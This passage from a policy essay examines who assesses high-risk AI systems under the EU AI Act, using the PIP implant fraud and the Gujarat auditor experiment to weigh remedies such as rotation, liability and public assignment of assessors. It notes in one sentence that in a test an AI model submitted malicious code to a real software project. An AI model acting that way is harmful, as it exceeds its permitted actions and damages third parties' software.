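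Progress towards the first designations has been slow. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a large testing and certification company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation supports an application but doesn't replace designation. TÜV SÜD, another large certifier, tells customers that the procedures for designating bodies are still under way, and meanwhile sells early attestations that show manufacturers how close their AI systems are to compliance. The codes that authorities must use when they notify a body have existed only since July 2026.

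### Who certifies management systems?

Certifiers of AI management systems have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier must show that its audit teams understand AI technology, its risks and its effects on people, as well as the client's business. The standard also has rules on how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering very short audits.

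ISO/IEC 42006 was written for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that the Commission rejected as a basis for Article 17 of the AI Act. A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has useful experience for assessing the provider's organisation, but it does not have to be able to measure how often the triage assistant misses a heart attack.

### Certification companies or AI evaluation organisations?

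Two kinds of organisation might do the assessments. Certification companies such as DEKRA and TÜV SÜD have audited factories and medical device makers for decades. AI evaluation organisations are much younger, and include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and commercial testing firms like those in the Singapore pilot.

| | Certification companies | AI evaluation organisations |
|---|---|---|
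| Main strength | Audits, traceable records, decisions that can survive a lawsuit | Designing tests and interpreting unexpected model behaviour |
| Likely weakness | May accept a complete file without finding a flaw in the model | May find the flaw without knowing whether the law allows it |
| Possible conflict of interest | Income from repeat certification of the same clients | Advisory work for developers, or dependence on them for access |
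| Main obstacle to designation | Hiring staff who understand general-purpose models | Building formal procedures, insurance and legal expertise |

The triage assistant's assessment needs both an experienced auditor and a model tester. The auditor would notice that nobody had signed the test report, or that the company had changed the software after the tests. The model tester would be more likely to notice that the test cases were all variations on 30 templates. Organisations that test capable agents also need rules on containment, because in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

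The simplest arrangement is for a certification company to become the notified body and hire an evaluation organisation to run the tests. Article 33 of the Act permits subcontracting only if the provider agrees, so a provider could reject the evaluator most likely to find problems. The notified body remains responsible for the result and must understand the tests well enough to challenge them. One language model expert on staff may not be enough, partly because that person could leave.

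Evaluation organisations would have to change how they work to become notified bodies themselves. A notified body couldn't suggest improvements to a client's tool, as SoftServe did in Singapore, and then decide whether to certify it.

### Can a client-paid assessor be reliable?

A provider normally chooses and pays its notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers. Its authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in the system, but their main concern is that procedures borrowed from product law may not suit AI.

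#### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women around the world received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the company's quality system.

According to the EU Court of Justice's *Schmitt* judgment (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

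The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This left a gap, because an assessor who never examines business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

The PIP case proves that a fraud can go undetected through ten years of audits when the client knows the dates and chooses the documents. This weakness matters for AI because Annex VII of the AI Act also relies on the provider's quality system and technical documentation. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't prove that the assessor was lenient because PIP paid it.

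The triage company could deceive its notified body more easily than PIP did, because it could use an expensive model for the assessment and a cheaper one in hospitals without having to move any physical materials. The equivalent of checking PIP's invoices would be to compare the model developer's bills with the version named on the certificate. The assessor could also run test cases through a hospital's working system without telling the company the date.

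#### An experiment with auditors

Better evidence about the effect of payment comes from outside product safety. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

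For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much. They would be harder to reproduce for AI than for chimney emissions, because two assessors may honestly disagree about whether a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Notified bodies also face closer supervision than the auditors in Gujarat did. Still, the results are a strong reason not to rely on an assessor's professional integrity alone.

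#### Stricter checks and longer queues

After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced audit of the manufacturer at least once every five years. It also made every notified body apply for a new designation. Team-NB, the association of these bodies, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that the number designated was 18 in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

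Certificates took even longer. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's figures when it proposed extending the deadlines in January 2023. Legislators then moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

The number of certificates under this regulation and the related law on diagnostic tests rose from 2,780 in 2022 to 5,627 in 2023 and 17,260 by the end of 2025, according to *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026). The number of designated bodies is a poor measure of capacity, because two of the 41 bodies in the survey had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

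Incomplete applications also contributed to the delays because they need extra rounds of review, as Team-NB told the Commission in comments on the AI Act reported by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. Team-NB warned that a lack of notified bodies would jeopardise the Act's enforcement and delay new products. Its members would benefit from faster designation, but their experience with medical devices makes the warning credible.

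Eglovitch also reports that growth slowed in 2025 and that notified bodies cut staff because they had less work. Postponing a deadline gives assessors more time, but it can also remove the demand that would have paid for more assessors. The AI Act's high-risk rules have now been postponed too, so a certification company may hesitate to hire machine learning experts in 2026 for applications that arrive in 2028.

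Far fewer systems will go to notified bodies under the AI Act than under medical device law, but there could still be a severe shortage of bodies for particular combinations of codes. If only two bodies held both AIB 0203 and AIH 0301, and one had a conflict of interest, the call-centre company would have only one possible assessor. Governments should count applications, refusals and waiting times for each combination from the start. The Austrian public health institute GÖG (2026) already surveys medical device bodies every two months, and all 39 bodies took part in its first survey in 2023.

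### What would make assessors more reliable?

#### Accreditation and supervision

An accreditation body can watch an assessor at work, check its staff's qualifications and withdraw its accreditation. It could also give several assessors the same AI system with ten planted faults and compare how many each finds. Laboratories already compare measurements in this way. If one assessor found nine faults and another found three, their certificates would not provide the same assurance.

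Accreditation is optional under the AI Act, and it checks an assessor's general competence rather than each decision. Article 37 requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, if there are later reasons to doubt an assessor's competence (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*). But someone has to notice those reasons first, and a lenient assessor's clients have no motive to complain.

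Notified bodies must also tell each other when they refuse or withdraw a certificate. This makes it harder for a provider to hide a refusal from the next body it approaches, but it does not stop providers from choosing a lenient body in the first place.

#### Liability

An assessor that may have to compensate injured patients has a reason to check more carefully. But the *Schmitt* judgment left national law to decide when a notified body is liable, and the results differed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a French appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

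The sums can also exceed what an assessor could pay. Schmitt asked for €40,000, and if 300,000 women had each won that amount, the total would have been €12 billion. An insurer would probably cap its cover well below this, and an assessor facing unlimited liability might refuse to certify general-purpose AI. Liability works best for failures that a court can trace to the assessor, such as ignoring a failed test, and works poorly for discrimination that applicants never discover.

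#### Rotation

Rules could require a provider to change its assessor after a fixed period. EU law already requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their financial auditors, generally after ten years. A new assessor has no earlier decision to defend and may notice what its predecessor missed.

The new assessor also has to learn the system from the beginning, which costs money and may cause mistakes in the first year. Rotation would be impossible if only one body held the right codes. Replacing only the lead assessor is cheaper, but the notified body would still have a financial interest in keeping the client.

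#### Public assignment

A public authority could choose a qualified assessor, as the Commission apparently will for the few systems whose third-party assessment the AI Office oversees. The provider would pay into a fund and the authority would pay the assessor a fixed fee, so the assessor would have no commercial reason to please the provider. Of the four remedies, this one most directly addresses the problem that the Gujarat experiment measured.

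To assign assessors, the authority would need to know which bodies were competent for which systems, and even the AI Office has only a small unit for evaluating models. A fixed fee would also give assessors a new reason to stop early, since a body may earn the same for 50 hours of testing as for 200. The authority would therefore have to repeat a sample of the tests itself or pay somebody else to do so. It could start by assigning assessors only for the riskiest systems and let providers of other systems choose their own. Researchers could then compare how often the two groups of assessors find serious faults.
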